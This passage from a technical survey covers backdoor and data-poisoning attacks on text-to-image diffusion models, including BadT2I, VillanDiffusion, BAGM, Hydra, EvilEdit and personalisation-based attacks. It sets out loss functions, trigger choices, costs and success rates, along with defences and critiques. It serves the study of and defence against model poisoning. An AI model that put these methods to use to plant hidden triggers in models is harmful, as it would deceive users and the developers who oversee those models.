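Zhai and colleagues use the teacher because they have only 250 cat photographs, and the U-Net could overfit to them under the ordinary loss. The teacher can already generate cats in general, so the U-Net only has to apply that ability to a new caption.

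For the style backdoor, the attacker adds the trigger to an ordinary caption and gives the teacher the same caption with a style description at the end, such as "watercolor painting":

L_style = E‖ε_θ(z_t, t, τ([T] y)) − ε̂(z_t, t, τ(y + style))‖²

The training images don't need to be watercolours, since the style comes entirely from the teacher's caption. The backdoor is effectively a text-text pair, like those in Rickrolling, but it changes the denoiser because the loss compares noise predictions instead of text embeddings.

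A pixel sample is an ordinary captioned image, so it would work in someone else's dataset. The object and style losses need two captions for each image and a frozen teacher, so only a person who runs the training can use them in this form.

### Why the attacker also trains on clean captions

On their own, the three backdoor losses would let the U-Net produce the target for every prompt. Zhai and colleagues therefore add a regularisation loss, the denoiser's counterpart to the utility loss in Rickrolling, which compares the two U-Nets on clean captions:

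L_reg = E‖ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y)) − ε̂(z_t, t, τ(y))‖²

The total loss is λ · L_backdoor + (1 − λ) · L_reg, with λ = 0.5 in the main experiments. For the object backdoor, the clean samples are 250 photographs of dogs with their original captions, so that "dog" without the trigger still produces a dog.

Adding clean samples trained with the ordinary denoising loss would also help keep the model normal, but the frozen copy is a steadier reference. The two U-Nets are identical at first, so L_reg starts at zero and grows only if the altered U-Net drifts from the frozen one. The ordinary loss is never zero, because no network can predict random noise exactly, and it also pulls the model towards whatever images the attacker uses.

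Zhai and colleagues used the pixel backdoor to compare training with L_reg, at different values of λ, to training on a plain mixture of clean and poisoned samples, at different poisoning rates. Each method ran for 4,000 training steps. The models trained with L_reg had a better FID throughout and reproduced the patch more accurately. Plain poisoning also planted the backdoor, more effectively at higher poisoning rates, but with a worse trade-off between image quality and backdoor accuracy.

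The regularisation loss can also make a trigger more precise. When Zhai and colleagues used plain poisoning with the trigger "I love diffusion", the patch also appeared for prompts that contained only some of those words. After they added such partial matches to the clean captions in L_reg, the patch appeared only when the full phrase came at the start of the prompt. A defender who tests single suspicious words could therefore miss a backdoor that responds to a whole phrase.

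### Data, training cost and success rates

Each object backdoor used 500 image-caption pairs, 250 for each of the two objects. The pixel and style backdoors used general LAION-Aesthetics data. Training ran on four A100 graphics cards with a batch size of 16. A pixel backdoor took 2,000 steps, which ran in less than two hours. An object backdoor took 8,000 steps, or about 256 passes through its 500 pairs.

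To measure ASR, Zhai and colleagues trained a separate image classifier for each kind of backdoor. They calculated FID from 10,000 MS-COCO captions without the trigger. The clean model's FID was 12.97.

| Backdoor | Target | Steps | FID | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Landscape picture | 2,000 | 13.00 | 97.8% |
| Pixel | Line drawing of a face | 2,000 | 13.30 | 88.5% |
| Pixel | Letter M | 2,000 | 13.44 | 98.8% |
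| Object | Dog becomes cat | 8,000 | 12.75 | 65.8% |
| Object | Motorbike becomes bicycle | 8,000 | 12.95 | 73.0% |
| Style | Black-and-white photo | 8,000 | 13.16 | 75.7% |
| Style | Watercolour | 8,000 | 13.25 | 60.1% |
| Style | Oil painting | 8,000 | 13.16 | 64.9% |

The pixel backdoors worked better and needed a quarter of the training. Zhai and colleagues conclude that diffusion models learn pixel information faster than meaning. But the pixel backdoors may be easier to learn simply because the patch is the same in every sample, while cats and watercolours vary.

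The object and style figures are also less certain. The object classifiers were right only a little over 90% of the time on real photographs, and Zhai and colleagues report no ASR for the clean model. Some of the apparent successes and failures could be classifier errors. As with text encoders, the FID scores are evidence of good image quality only for typical prompts.

The object backdoor learned more than a swap of two words. A triggered prompt for a "puppy" produced a kitten, although Zhai and colleagues had not used "puppy" to select the training captions. They also used cross-attention to map which parts of the image responded to the trigger. The patch responded with the pixel backdoor, the features that distinguish a cat from a dog (such as the whiskers and ears) with the object backdoor, and the whole image with the style backdoor.

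### Survival after further training

A backdoor can survive fine-tuning on clean data, which matters because many users fine-tune a downloaded model on their own images. Zhai and colleagues planted the landscape patch with 4,000 steps of training, then fine-tuned the model on clean LAION-Aesthetics data for another 10,000. Afterward, the mean squared error between the corner of the output and the target patch was only 0.068, well below that of a clean model.

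The clean captions don't contain the trigger, so the loss never directly penalises what the U-Net does when the trigger is present. When Zhai and colleagues inserted the trigger at the start of some of the clean captions, where it had been during the attack, the backdoor disappeared soon after fine-tuning began. Inserting it at random positions weakened the backdoor more slowly. A defender who knows the trigger and its position can therefore remove the backdoor with little fine-tuning, but most defenders know neither. Zhai and colleagues ran this experiment only on a pixel backdoor, the kind that the model learns most firmly.

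Filtering the prompts instead of retraining the model weakened the backdoor but considerably reduced image quality. Zhai and colleagues tried ONION, a defence from text classification that uses a language model to delete words that look out of place. At its strictest setting, it cut the ASR of the landscape patch from 97.8% to 17.8%, but FID rose to 18.86 because the filter also removed meaningful words from clean prompts.

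### VillanDiffusion and the case against data poisoning

A month after BadT2I, Chou, Chen and Ho (2023) extended their BadDiffusion work to captions in *VillanDiffusion*. They describe a general method for planting backdoors in diffusion models, with the trigger either in the starting noise or in the prompt. They present the prompt version as the first backdoor in a text-to-image model that leaves the text encoder untouched, although BadT2I had already done this.

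The target is always one fixed picture, either a cat or a hooded hacker. For each training image x with caption p, the program also makes a poisoned sample from the target picture x* and the same caption with the trigger g at the end. The loss adds the two together:

L = η_c · ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, τ(p))‖² + η_p · ‖ε − ε_θ(x*_t, t, τ(p + g))‖²

Chou and colleagues set the weights η_c and η_p both to 1. They froze the text encoder of Stable Diffusion v1.4 and trained a small LoRA adapter for 50,000 steps, one image at a time. Their two datasets were 833 captioned Pokémon pictures and a set of celebrity faces with descriptions.

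Chou and colleagues also write that "traditional data poisoning does not work with diffusion models". Their reason is that a diffusion model learns the score function of its training images, not the images themselves. The score is the direction in which a noisy image would have to change to become more probable. It is closely tied to the noise prediction:

ε_θ(x_t, t) ≈ −√(1 − ᾱ_t) · ∇ log q(x_t),

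where q is the distribution of noisy images at timestep t.

The argument makes sense when the trigger is in the noise. Someone attacking an image classifier can stamp a trigger on a picture and change its label. In diffusion training, however, the model's inputs are made by adding plain noise to clean pictures, so stamping the pictures would only teach the model to draw stamped pictures. To link patterned noise to a target, the attacker has to add correction terms to the training, as BadDiffusion and the noise version of VillanDiffusion do.

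It doesn't carry over to triggers in captions, because both terms of the loss above are ordinary denoising losses with no correction. With equal weights, using this loss amounts to normal training on a dataset in which half the samples are poisoned. Zhai and colleagues confirmed with plain poisoning runs that such training can plant a backdoor, and later work on bilateral poisoning also leaves the loss unchanged. The harder problem for an attacker who controls only data is probably the number of poisoned samples needed, since few people could supply half of someone else's training set.

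### When the target leaks into clean prompts

VillanDiffusion has no frozen teacher to preserve the model's behavior on clean prompts, and some of its triggers caused severe damage. Chou and colleagues tested ten triggers, including made-up words, ordinary words and emoji. They counted an output as the target if its mean squared error from the target picture was below a set threshold. The table shows a few of their results for the hacker picture, averaged over three runs.

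| Dataset | Trigger | Target with trigger | Target without trigger | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | mignneko | 100% | 1% | 19.8 |
| Faces | anonymous | 81% | 2% | 20.9 |
| Faces | four dots | 21% | 11% | 36.6 |
| Pokémon | mignneko | 100% | 16% | 70.4 |
| Pokémon | latte coffee | 100% | 4% | 56.9 |
| Pokémon | anonymous | 88% | 78% | 184.0 |

With "anonymous" as the trigger on the Pokémon data, the model drew the hacker for most prompts, whether or not they contained the trigger, so anyone who tested it would notice. Chou and colleagues attribute such failures to "caption similarity", the cosine similarity between a caption's embeddings with and without the trigger. If the frozen encoder gives both captions nearly the same embeddings, the denoiser produces the target for both.

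Caption similarity can only be part of the explanation. It depends on the encoder, the captions and the trigger, but the results on the face data also varied with the target picture. The trigger "anonymous" produced the hacker 81% of the time and the cat only 4%. With "cat" as the trigger, the rates were 100% for the hacker and 53% for the cat. The difference may come from the target picture itself or from runs that failed to learn the backdoor.

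An attacker who can retrain the text encoder could move the two embeddings apart, but one who trains only the denoiser has to choose a trigger that the encoder already distinguishes well, which favours unusual words over common ones.

### BAGM: one set of images, two places to hide

So far, the text-image pairs have changed the denoiser because the attacker froze the text encoder. An attacker can also do the reverse.

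In *BAGM*, Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2023) imagine a fast-food company that pays the developer of an image generator to put its brand in the generated pictures. They collected 1,376 photographs of McDonald's burgers, Starbucks coffee and Coca-Cola drinks, and used 250 of each for training. The triggers are the everyday words "burger", "coffee" and "drink". The "shallow" attack fine-tunes the text encoder on these photographs, and the "deep" attack fine-tunes the U-Net. Truong and colleagues describe the two attacks in the same way.

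A third attack, called "surface", involves no training. The attacker alters the software that converts the prompt into tokens, so that it inserts the brand name whenever it finds the trigger word.

Vice and colleagues tested all three on Stable Diffusion, Kandinsky and DeepFloyd-IF, which has a T5-XXL text encoder. The first figure in each table cell is the share of pictures that a CLIP classifier labelled as the brand. The figure in brackets is the share whose automatically generated captions mentioned the brand. The rates for the clean models are calculated from the relative increases they report.

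| Model | Clean | Surface | Shallow (text encoder) | Deep (denoiser) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | about 14% | 47% (12%) | 88% (39%) | 76% (25%) |
| Kandinsky | about 17% | 70% (20%) | 69% (25%) | 60% (29%) |
| DeepFloyd-IF | about 22% | 88% (34%) | 71% (17%) | 67% (8%) |

Poisoning with the same photographs created a working backdoor in either network, so a user who suspects poisoned images can't assume that the text encoder is clean.

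The measured success of the attacks depends heavily on the evaluation method. On DeepFloyd-IF, the classifier found the brand in 67% of pictures from the deep attack, while the captions mentioned it in 8%. The classifier had to choose between the ordinary object, the branded one and "anything else", which may have led it to label any red-and-yellow burger wrapper as branded. The captioning tool can leave out a brand and still be correct, for example by describing a Starbucks cup as a cup of coffee. The true rate is probably between the two, and a logo that people barely notice may be enough for a covert advertiser.

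On DeepFloyd-IF, the surface attack beat both attacks that involved training, and on Kandinsky it did about as well as the shallow attack. These models could evidently generate the brands already, so changing the prompt was enough. Poisoned images are more useful to an attacker whose target the model can't yet generate, such as a new logo.

### Many backdoors in one model

People who share models online often fine-tune someone else's version and upload the result, so one model could collect backdoors from several attackers. In BadT2I, Zhai and colleagues trained one pixel, one object and one style backdoor into the same U-Net, each with its own trigger. The success rates were 98%, 62% and 73%, close to those of the separate models, and the FID was 13.49. But the test covered only three backdoors, which a single attacker had trained together.

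In *Awakening the Hydra*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a much harder case, in which eight attackers modified Stable Diffusion 1.5 one after another, each starting from the previous attacker's model. Together the attackers planted 50 to 500 backdoors, each of which turned one object into another when its trigger was present. Wang and colleagues ran this test with five existing attacks and their own, Hydra.

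The table gives their results on LAION prompts, as judged by people. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free prompts that produced a suitable picture. Nightshade is an attack that uses only poisoned training data.

| Attack | ASR, 50 backdoors | ASR, 500 | Clean accuracy, 50 | Clean accuracy, 500 | FID, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvilEdit | 78% | 26% | 60% | 22% | 80.9 |
| Rickrolling | 74% | 63% | 91% | 81% | 22.5 |
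| BAGM | 68% | 59% | 75% | 58% | 21.6 |
| VillanDiffusion | 0% | 0% | 36% | 30% | 23.2 |
| Nightshade | 82% | 87% | 83% | 59% | 21.6 |
| Hydra | 99% | 98% | 98% | 97% | 20.1 |

The clean model had an accuracy of 100% and an FID of 18.7. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to "implosion", a term from earlier research for the collapse of a model that has learned too many conflicting links between words and images. The backdoors share the same weights, so training one can disturb the others, and a word that several attackers tie to different pictures no longer has a stable meaning.

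The figures support this more clearly for clean prompts than for the backdoors. When the number of backdoors rose from 50 to 500, only EvilEdit lost most of its ASR, and Nightshade's rose slightly. Each human score is based on 100 pictures per model, each judged by one person, so differences of ten points may be due to chance. Clean accuracy, however, fell for all five older attacks, and by 17 points or more for three of them. Poor results on ordinary prompts would therefore usually reveal a model with hundreds of backdoors.

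VillanDiffusion probably scored zero because it fits the task poorly. It ties a trigger to one fixed picture, while the test requires a different object in a scene. The comparison leaves out BadT2I, whose object backdoor does fit the task.

To reduce the interference, Hydra first searches for rare words that already move the source object's embedding towards the target's and have little effect on other prompts. It then trains the text encoder to keep the triggers apart. Finally, it trains the encoder and the U-Net together. Some training samples combine a trigger with an unrelated caption and that caption's normal image. Like the near misses in BadT2I, these samples train the model to generate normal images when a trigger appears outside its assigned context.

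In tests with 50 backdoors, Wang and colleagues removed each of the first two parts in turn. With random triggers, ASR was still 93%, but clean accuracy fell from 98% to 45%. With the chosen triggers and ordinary fine-tuning, both figures were around 85%. They didn't test the trigger-with-normal-image samples separately, so it is unclear how much those samples contribute.

The attack also worked on newer models, with an ASR of 97% on SDXL and 95% on Stable Diffusion 3.5, whose denoiser is a transformer. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Hydra's ASR fell from 99% to 89% when five other attacks followed it. Clean fine-tuning also gradually weakened it, more when the user trained all the weights than when they trained only a LoRA adapter. Hydra therefore seems less durable than the landscape patch in BadT2I, though the two experiments measured different targets in different ways.

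### Triggers in both the prompt and the picture

Image-editing models take a picture and an instruction, such as "make it snowy", and return an altered picture, so an attacker can place triggers in both inputs. *TrojanEdit* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used an exclamation mark in the instruction and a 16-by-16-pixel white square in the picture. A poisoned sample contains both triggers and the attacker's target image. Both triggers are in inputs that the user supplies, unlike a pattern in the starting noise.

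The backdoor was meant to require both triggers, because an exclamation mark alone would often set it off by accident. Ordinary training didn't achieve this. On the editing model InstructPix2Pix, the exclamation mark alone produced the target 96% of the time, and the white square alone never did. Guo and colleagues state in their abstract that the visual trigger usually dominates, but their experiment and the rest of the paper indicate that the text trigger does.

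They attribute the imbalance to the gradients, which determine how much each training step changes the weights. The text trigger produces larger gradients than the square, so the model learns the text trigger and neglects the square. They corrected this by rescaling the two gradients during training. After this change, with 4% of the training set poisoned, the two triggers together succeeded 99% of the time on InstructPix2Pix, and neither worked alone.

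The experiment by Guo and colleagues is evidence that an editing model can learn to require both triggers, but the published algorithm doesn't explain how. It calculates one gradient from samples with only the text trigger and another from samples with only the square, and in both cases the desired output is the target image. This training should teach the model to respond to either trigger alone, which is the opposite of what they report. The rescaling also swaps the sizes of the two gradients instead of making them equal.

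## Personalised fine-tuning: backdoors from a few images, from 2023

An object backdoor in BadT2I took 500 captioned photographs and 8,000 training steps. Hobbyists personalise image generators with much less. About five photographs of their dog are enough to generate pictures of it in new places. In May 2023, the month BadT2I appeared, Yihao Huang and colleagues showed in *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (AAAI 2024) that the same tools plant a backdoor if the photographs don't match their captions.

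### Textual Inversion and DreamBooth

Huang and colleagues used two personalisation methods, both from 2022. Textual Inversion works on the input to the text encoder. The encoder has a dictionary that lists a vector for every token, and it builds the encoding of a prompt from these vectors. Textual Inversion adds one entry to the dictionary, freezes every other part of the model, and searches for the vector v that makes the model draw the user's subject:

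v* = argmin_v E‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y, v))‖²

This is the ordinary denoising loss. The latent z_t comes from the user's photographs, and y is a caption such as "a photo of a [V]", where [V] stands for the new word. τ(y, v) is the encoder's output when the new word has the vector v. Training changes only v, which consists of 768 numbers in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5. Because the denoiser is frozen, Textual Inversion can only find a vector for which the denoiser already draws something close to the photographs.

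DreamBooth keeps the dictionary as it is and fine-tunes the denoiser. *Fragile by Design* (2025) calls it the most widely adopted personalisation method. The user captions four to eight photographs with a rare string of letters, often "sks", followed by an ordinary noun. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) sets out the loss, which in terms of predicted noise is

L = E‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ("a photo of sks dog"))‖² + λ · E‖ε′ − ε_θ(z′_t, t, τ("a photo of a dog"))‖²

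The first term ties the rare string to the user's dog. Without the second, "prior-preservation" term, the model might start drawing that dog whenever anyone asks for a dog. The latents z′_t in this term come from pictures that the original model generated for the plain prompt "a photo of a dog", and training on them helps the denoiser keep generating other dogs. The term serves the same purpose as the regularisation loss in BadT2I, but for only one noun.

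### Turning a personalisation method into an attack

Neither loss depends on whether a picture fits its caption. If the attacker captions photographs of a pink backpack "[V] dog", Textual Inversion finds a vector that makes the frozen denoiser draw the backpack. DreamBooth changes the denoiser until the existing vectors for "[V] dog" make it draw the backpack. Both methods train on text-image pairs, although Textual Inversion stores the result on the text side of the model.

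Huang and colleagues call the Textual Inversion version a "nouveau-token" attack, which adds a new token to the dictionary, and the DreamBooth version a "legacy-token" attack, which reuses existing tokens. They assume the attacker controls training and then uploads the whole poisoned model to a sharing site.

Huang and colleagues used four to six photographs of one object, from a set released by DreamBooth's developers. The new-token attack ran for 2,000 steps and the existing-token attack for 300, on a single V100 graphics card. Both attacks target one particular object, whereas BadT2I's object backdoor produces an arbitrary cat. Huang and colleagues argue that targeting a particular object makes the attack more harmful, since a picture of a specific politician can cause more trouble than a picture of an unspecified person. In one demonstration, the phrase "young people" produced Donald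 Trump's face.

### The "beautiful car" example

Suppose the trigger is "beautiful car" and the target is a particular dog.

In the new-token attack, the attacker adds the whole phrase "beautiful car" to the dictionary as a single token. When a user types "a photo of a beautiful car on a road", the tokenizer looks up the new entry instead of splitting the phrase into two words, and that entry's vector makes the denoiser draw the dog. A prompt that contains only "car" or only "beautiful" uses the old entries, and the denoiser is unchanged, so the model behaves as it did before the attack. The sample pictures that Huang and colleagues show for "beautiful", "car" and "dog" all look normal.

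In the existing-token attack, the tokenizer splits "beautiful car" into "beautiful" and "car", and training doesn't change either word's vector. The denoiser can lower the loss only by learning to draw a dog from those vectors. But "a photo of a car" gives the denoiser nearly the same vectors, so the pictures for that prompt change too. In the sample pictures, the attack affected both "beautiful" and "car" on their own, while "beautiful car" produced the dog only some of the time. Huang and colleagues attribute this inconsistency to a conflict between the cars the model already associates with the phrase and the dog it is now trained to draw, with each picture showing one or the other.

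A made-up word causes less conflict because the model has few associations with it. With "[V] car" as the trigger, the existing-token attack seemed to attach the dog mainly to "[V]", and the sample pictures for plain "car" looked normal. However, few users would type a made-up word by accident, which is a drawback for the attacker.

New tokens can also reveal the backdoor's target when they are used in other phrases. Huang and colleagues tied "[V]" on its own to a particular drinks can, and the model then drew a "[V] car" with a texture like the can's. When they entered the two-word phrase "[V] dog" as the new token, other combinations such as "[V] can" no longer revealed the target. A three-word trigger, "small nice cat", also worked.

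### Success rates and the number of images

Huang and colleagues measured the attack success rate for two triggers, "[V] car" and "[V] fridge", each with 15 different target objects. They generated 100 pictures for each combination and used CLIP to decide whether each picture was closer to the target's category or to the category named in the trigger. The new-token attack averaged 99.3%. Their figures for the existing-token attack average about 85% for "[V] car" and 99% for "[V] fridge". Its lowest result was 44%, for a bowl of berries with "[V] car". The existing-token attack is therefore more effective, at least with some nouns, than their verdict that it lacks "good effectiveness" suggests.

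The paper compares its 99.3% with 69.4% for BadT2I. The 69.4% is exactly the average of the results for the two object backdoors in the BadT2I paper, so it probably comes from there. If so, the comparison mixes different targets, prompts and classifiers. CLIP also chose only between two categories, so its result can't establish whether the picture shows the particular dog the attacker wanted.

In another experiment, Huang and colleagues always trained on six pictures but varied how many showed the target, a dog. The clean model had generated the rest, which showed the object named in the trigger.

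| Dog pictures out of six | New token, "[V] car" | New token, "[V] fridge" | Existing tokens, "[V] car" | Existing tokens, "[V] fridge" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| 3 | 75% | 49% | 0% | 60% |
| 4 | 73% | 77% | 3% | 100% |
| 5 | 98% | 99% | 15% | 100% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 77% | 100% |

With two dog pictures out of six, every version failed. The attack needs few images, but they have to make up most of the pictures that share the trigger's caption. The low image count is therefore weak evidence of what a data-only attacker could achieve, because such an attacker's samples are mixed with other people's. Huang and colleagues also suggest that a single image can be enough, but this experiment doesn't test that, since the single dog picture always came with five pictures of something else.

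Other groups got lower success rates from the same methods. *EvilEdit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports 69.8% for the existing-token attack with "beautiful cat" as the trigger and a zebra as the target. *Key-Value Mapping-Based Text-to-Image Diffusion Model Backdoor Attacks* (Chai, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports 63.2% with existing tokens and 79.0% with a new token, using a teddy bear as the target. The near-perfect figure for Textual Inversion seems to depend on the target, the trigger or the settings.

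### Damage to ordinary prompts

Huang and colleagues tested how the poisoned models behave without a trigger by prompting ten of each type for seven ordinary objects. The clean model generated the right object at least 94% of the time. The new-token models averaged 99% or 100% for every object, which is expected because their only change is an extra dictionary entry.

On average, the existing-token models drew a car for only 21% of car prompts, a backpack for 9% and a fridge for 6%. Their best result was 43%, for the dog. These figures contradict the sample pictures in which "[V] car" left the plain word "car" intact, but they are better evidence because each is based on hundreds of pictures.

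The test prompts may have exaggerated the damage a typical user would see. They consisted of "a photo of" followed by an object, almost the same as the training captions, so the denoiser may have linked the target to the sentence pattern as well as to the trigger. On varied MS-COCO captions, Wang, Guo and colleagues found that the existing-token attack raised FID from 16.2 to 21.1. This was worse than the other attacks they tested, but image quality did not collapse.

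DreamBooth's prior-preservation term is designed to prevent this sort of damage, and an attacker can use it for the same purpose. Chai and colleagues tested this with AttnBackdoor, an attack that fine-tunes only the key and value matrices in the denoiser's cross-attention layers. When they trained on target pictures alone, the plain noun produced the target 85.3% of the time. Adding an equal number of normal pictures, which the original model had generated for the plain noun, cut that rate to 11.2% and lowered the attack success rate only from 94.2% to 91.0%. An attacker can easily obtain these normal pictures from the model being attacked, but they protect only the noun they show. AttnBackdoor's FID in the main comparison was 38.5, the worst of the six attacks.

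### Checking the dictionary

Huang and colleagues consider the new-token attack hard to defend against, because a user with access to the model could test the added tokens but wouldn't know which of the tens of thousands of entries are new. This seems too pessimistic for a model based on Stable Diffusion, whose original dictionary is public. A program can compare the two dictionaries and list every added entry. An entry such as "beautiful car" would be suspicious, because the standard dictionary contains words and fragments of words, not phrases.

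Every honest use of Textual Inversion adds an entry, so an added entry isn't proof of an attack. A user can generate a few pictures from each added entry to see what it does. Replacing the tokenizer and text encoder with clean copies removes the backdoor. Neither measure helps against the existing-token attack, which adds no entries and changes only the denoiser.

The same technique has a legitimate use. Huang and colleagues suggest that a company could tie a secret phrase to pictures with its logo before releasing a model. If a competitor later claimed the model as its own, the company could enter the phrase and show the resulting logo as evidence.

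### Why so few images are enough

A pretrained model can already draw dogs, backpacks and teapots from many angles and in many settings, so the attacker only has to connect a phrase to something the model can draw. The new-token attack shows this most clearly, because 768 numbers are enough to make an unchanged denoiser draw the target. Huang and colleagues estimate that an attack of this kind takes tens of minutes on one graphics card, compared with hundreds or thousands of GPU days to train a model from scratch.

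This doesn't fully explain why the personalisation attacks need less training than BadT2I, which also starts from a pretrained model that can draw cats. The difference is partly that their task is narrower. BadT2I has to turn dogs into cats across varied captions while still producing dogs for clean prompts, and half of its 500 pairs serve the second purpose. Huang and colleagues trained on one object with short captions and measured ASR on equally short prompts. The existing-token attack also lacked effective protection for clean prompts, with the results described above.

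An attacker who only needs to link a trigger to a target may not need gradient training either. Later attacks reduced the computation further by calculating the weight change directly or by training fewer weights.

### EvilEdit: calculating the weights directly

EvilEdit (2024) requires no training. It rewrites the key and value matrices, W_K and W_V, through which the text vectors enter the denoiser. Wang, Guo and colleagues adapted the approach from methods developers use to correct a model's default associations with a concept.

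Let c be the text encoder's vector for the trigger and c_target its vector for the target. For each matrix W, the attacker wants a new matrix W* that treats the trigger as the old matrix treated the target, while staying close to the old matrix otherwise:

minimise ‖W*c − W·c_target‖² + λ‖W* − W‖²

The second term penalises changes to the matrix, and λ sets its weight. Both terms are squares, so the minimum has an exact formula and a computer can evaluate it in one pass. If the trigger is a single vector, the effect on any other text vector x works out as

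W*x = Wx + [(c · x) / (λ + ‖c‖²)] · W(c_target − c)

The fraction measures how much x overlaps with the trigger. When x is the trigger and λ is small, the fraction is close to 1 and the result is almost W·c_target, so the denoiser receives nearly the same input as it would for the target. When x has no overlap with the trigger, the fraction is zero and the output doesn't change.

When the trigger is a phrase, a single word from it can also set off the backdoor, because similar text has similar vectors. The vector for "cat", for example, overlaps strongly with the one for "beautiful cat". Wang, Guo and colleagues address this with a "protected whitelist", which adds a term for each word in the phrase that penalises any change in the matrix's output for that word alone. The optimisation problem still has an exact solution with these terms added. In their sample pictures, "cat" and "beautiful"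 could each activate the backdoor without the whitelist but gave normal results with it.

EvilEdit took one second to edit Stable Diffusion 1.5 and changed 19.2 million weights, or 2.2% of the U-Net. With "beautiful cat" as the trigger and a zebra as the target, all 1,000 test images showed a zebra, and FID rose by only 0.13. The test used a single short prompt, so the success rate may be lower with longer ones. With five backdoors in one model, the success rate was still 99.5%. The method didn't scale much further in the *Hydra* experiments, which tested 50 or more EvilEdit backdoors in one model.

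Because the target is a text vector, the basic version can only produce what the attacker can describe in words. For a target that is easier to show than to describe, Wang, Guo and colleagues first run Textual Inversion on a picture and use the resulting vector as c_target. This adds 301 seconds. They list the variant as using no samples, although it needs the target picture.

They also fine-tuned a backdoored model on captioned Pokémon pictures, as an ordinary user might, and the backdoor survived. They report an ASR of up to 90% after 1,500 steps in the introduction, but up to 80% in the section on the experiment. *REDEditing* (2025) builds on this kind of attack. It tries to transfer related attributes of the target as well as the target itself, and adds a constraint to protect unrelated knowledge.

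### BadBlocks: training a small part of the denoiser

*BadBlocks* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) returns to training on poisoned images, but trains only selected layers in the U-Net's upsampling blocks, where the latent grows back to full size. These layers hold about 18 million of Stable Diffusion's 1,066 million weights, and the rest stay frozen. The last upsampling block was particularly important.

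Training only one type of layer wasn't enough to create the backdoor. Training more blocks didn't reliably help, and training too many weakened it. The number of weights an attacker changes is therefore a poor predictor of the attack's strength. *STEDiff* likewise argues that much of standard backdoor training is redundant.

BadBlocks needed 5.6 GB of graphics memory, compared with 18.5 GB for BadT2I. One pass through 20,000 samples on an A40 card took 1.4 hours, compared with 7.5 hours for BadT2I. Wu and colleagues also ran the attack on consumer cards such as the RTX 3060. Their comparison with VillanDiffusion is less fair because they list it as training all 1,066 million weights, but VillanDiffusion's original text-to-image experiments trained only a LoRA adapter.

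On three models, including Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, ASR was above 99.8%. FID on version 1.5 rose from 17.98 to 18.78, while training the full U-Net at the same poisoning rate made FID 73% worse. The method saves computation but still needs many poisoned images to work well. When fewer than 10% of training samples were poisoned, the model still produced the target but rendered its details poorly. In a set of 20,000 samples, 10% is 2,000 images, hundreds of times as many as Huang and colleagues used.

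### Ten poisoned samples with an everyday trigger

Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Practical, Generalizable and Robust Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, reduced the number of poisoned images while using triggers that people would type in ordinary use. They used a language model to suggest words that fit naturally into a prompt, such as "hand" in "a banana and a hand" or "rider" in "a bicycle and a rider". The target can be an unrelated picture, such as a chessboard pattern.

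Common words make difficult triggers because the model has already seen a word like "cat" with many pictures of cats. Dai and colleagues therefore add a faint perturbation to the target picture to increase its CLIP similarity to the triggered prompt. This raised the similarity from an average of 0.21 to between 0.67 and 0.83, compared with about 0.33 for genuine pairs. The attacker then fine-tunes the model on a mixture of these poisoned samples and clean ones. With ten poisoned samples, Dai and colleagues report an attack success rate above 90% and little loss of quality on clean prompts.

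They argue that the perturbation makes the link easier to learn by bringing the picture closer in meaning to the prompt. It isn't obvious how this would work, because CLIP's image encoder plays no part in fine-tuning. The denoiser receives the compressed picture and the caption's text vectors, and a pattern that misleads the image encoder may not have a similar effect on the denoiser. Some of the targets are also very simple, including a plain colour, and BadT2I's pixel backdoors had already shown that a fixed pattern is easy to learn.

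### Costs compared

The table compares the resources these attacks need, with BadT2I's object backdoor for reference. The times come from different graphics cards, so they are only a rough guide. In the last column, "yes" means the poisoned samples have the form of ordinary captioned images and could plant the backdoor through ordinary denoiser training.

| Attack | Images | Weights changed | Time | Data poisoning? |
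|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, object | 500, half of them clean | 860 million | About 12 hours | No, it needs a teacher model |
| New token (Textual Inversion) | 4–6 | 768 | About 9 minutes | No, it needs a new dictionary entry |
| Existing tokens (DreamBooth) | 4–6 | 860 million | 2–9 minutes | Yes |
| EvilEdit, text target | 0 | 19 million | 1 second | No |
| EvilEdit, image target | 1 | 19 million | About 5 minutes | No |
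| BadBlocks | 20,000, mostly clean at a 10% poisoning rate | 18 million | About 7 hours for five passes | Yes, but the saving requires frozen layers |
| Dai and colleagues | 10 poisoned, plus clean ones | – | – | Yes |

Published weight counts can overstate how much an attack trains. Chai and colleagues list 38 million weights for the new-token attack, which is the size of CLIP's entire dictionary, but the method learns only one entry.

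The attacks that need the fewest resources, EvilEdit and the new-token attack, are not data poisoning. They need so little because the attacker has the model's files and can change only the relevant parameters. *When LoRA Betrays* (2026) points out that these attacks are limited because the victim has to download a compromised base model. Attackers can avoid this by distributing a LoRA adapter instead.

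The attacks marked "yes" could in principle work through someone else's dataset, but these experiments don't test that. Huang and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, and Dai and colleagues all give the attacker control of the fine-tuning, so the attacker decides how many clean samples accompany the poisoned ones and how often the model trains on each. Ten poisoned images are a much larger share of a set the attacker assembled than of the millions of images a developer collects from the web.

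## Attackers who can only add training data, 2023 to 2026

A data-only attacker controls nothing about the training except some of the pictures and captions.

Attackers can get poisoned data into a training set because many large datasets are lists of captions and web addresses, and anyone who buys an expired address can put a new picture there. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor* that captions are harder to change, since developers may already have downloaded them. An attacker who buys an address can pair an old caption about a dog with a photograph of a cat, but can't add a made-up word to that caption. To plant an unusual trigger, the attacker has to publish new pictures with new descriptions and wait for someone to collect them. Ordinary words are therefore more practical triggers, and most research on data-only attackers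 uses them.

### Mislabelled images and an unchanged loss

In *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls* (2023, published at NeurIPS 2024), Pan, Yao and colleagues tested whether mislabelled pictures alone can corrupt a diffusion model, without changes to the training code. They adapted BadNets, a 2017 attack on image classifiers that stamps a small pattern on some training pictures and mislabels them.

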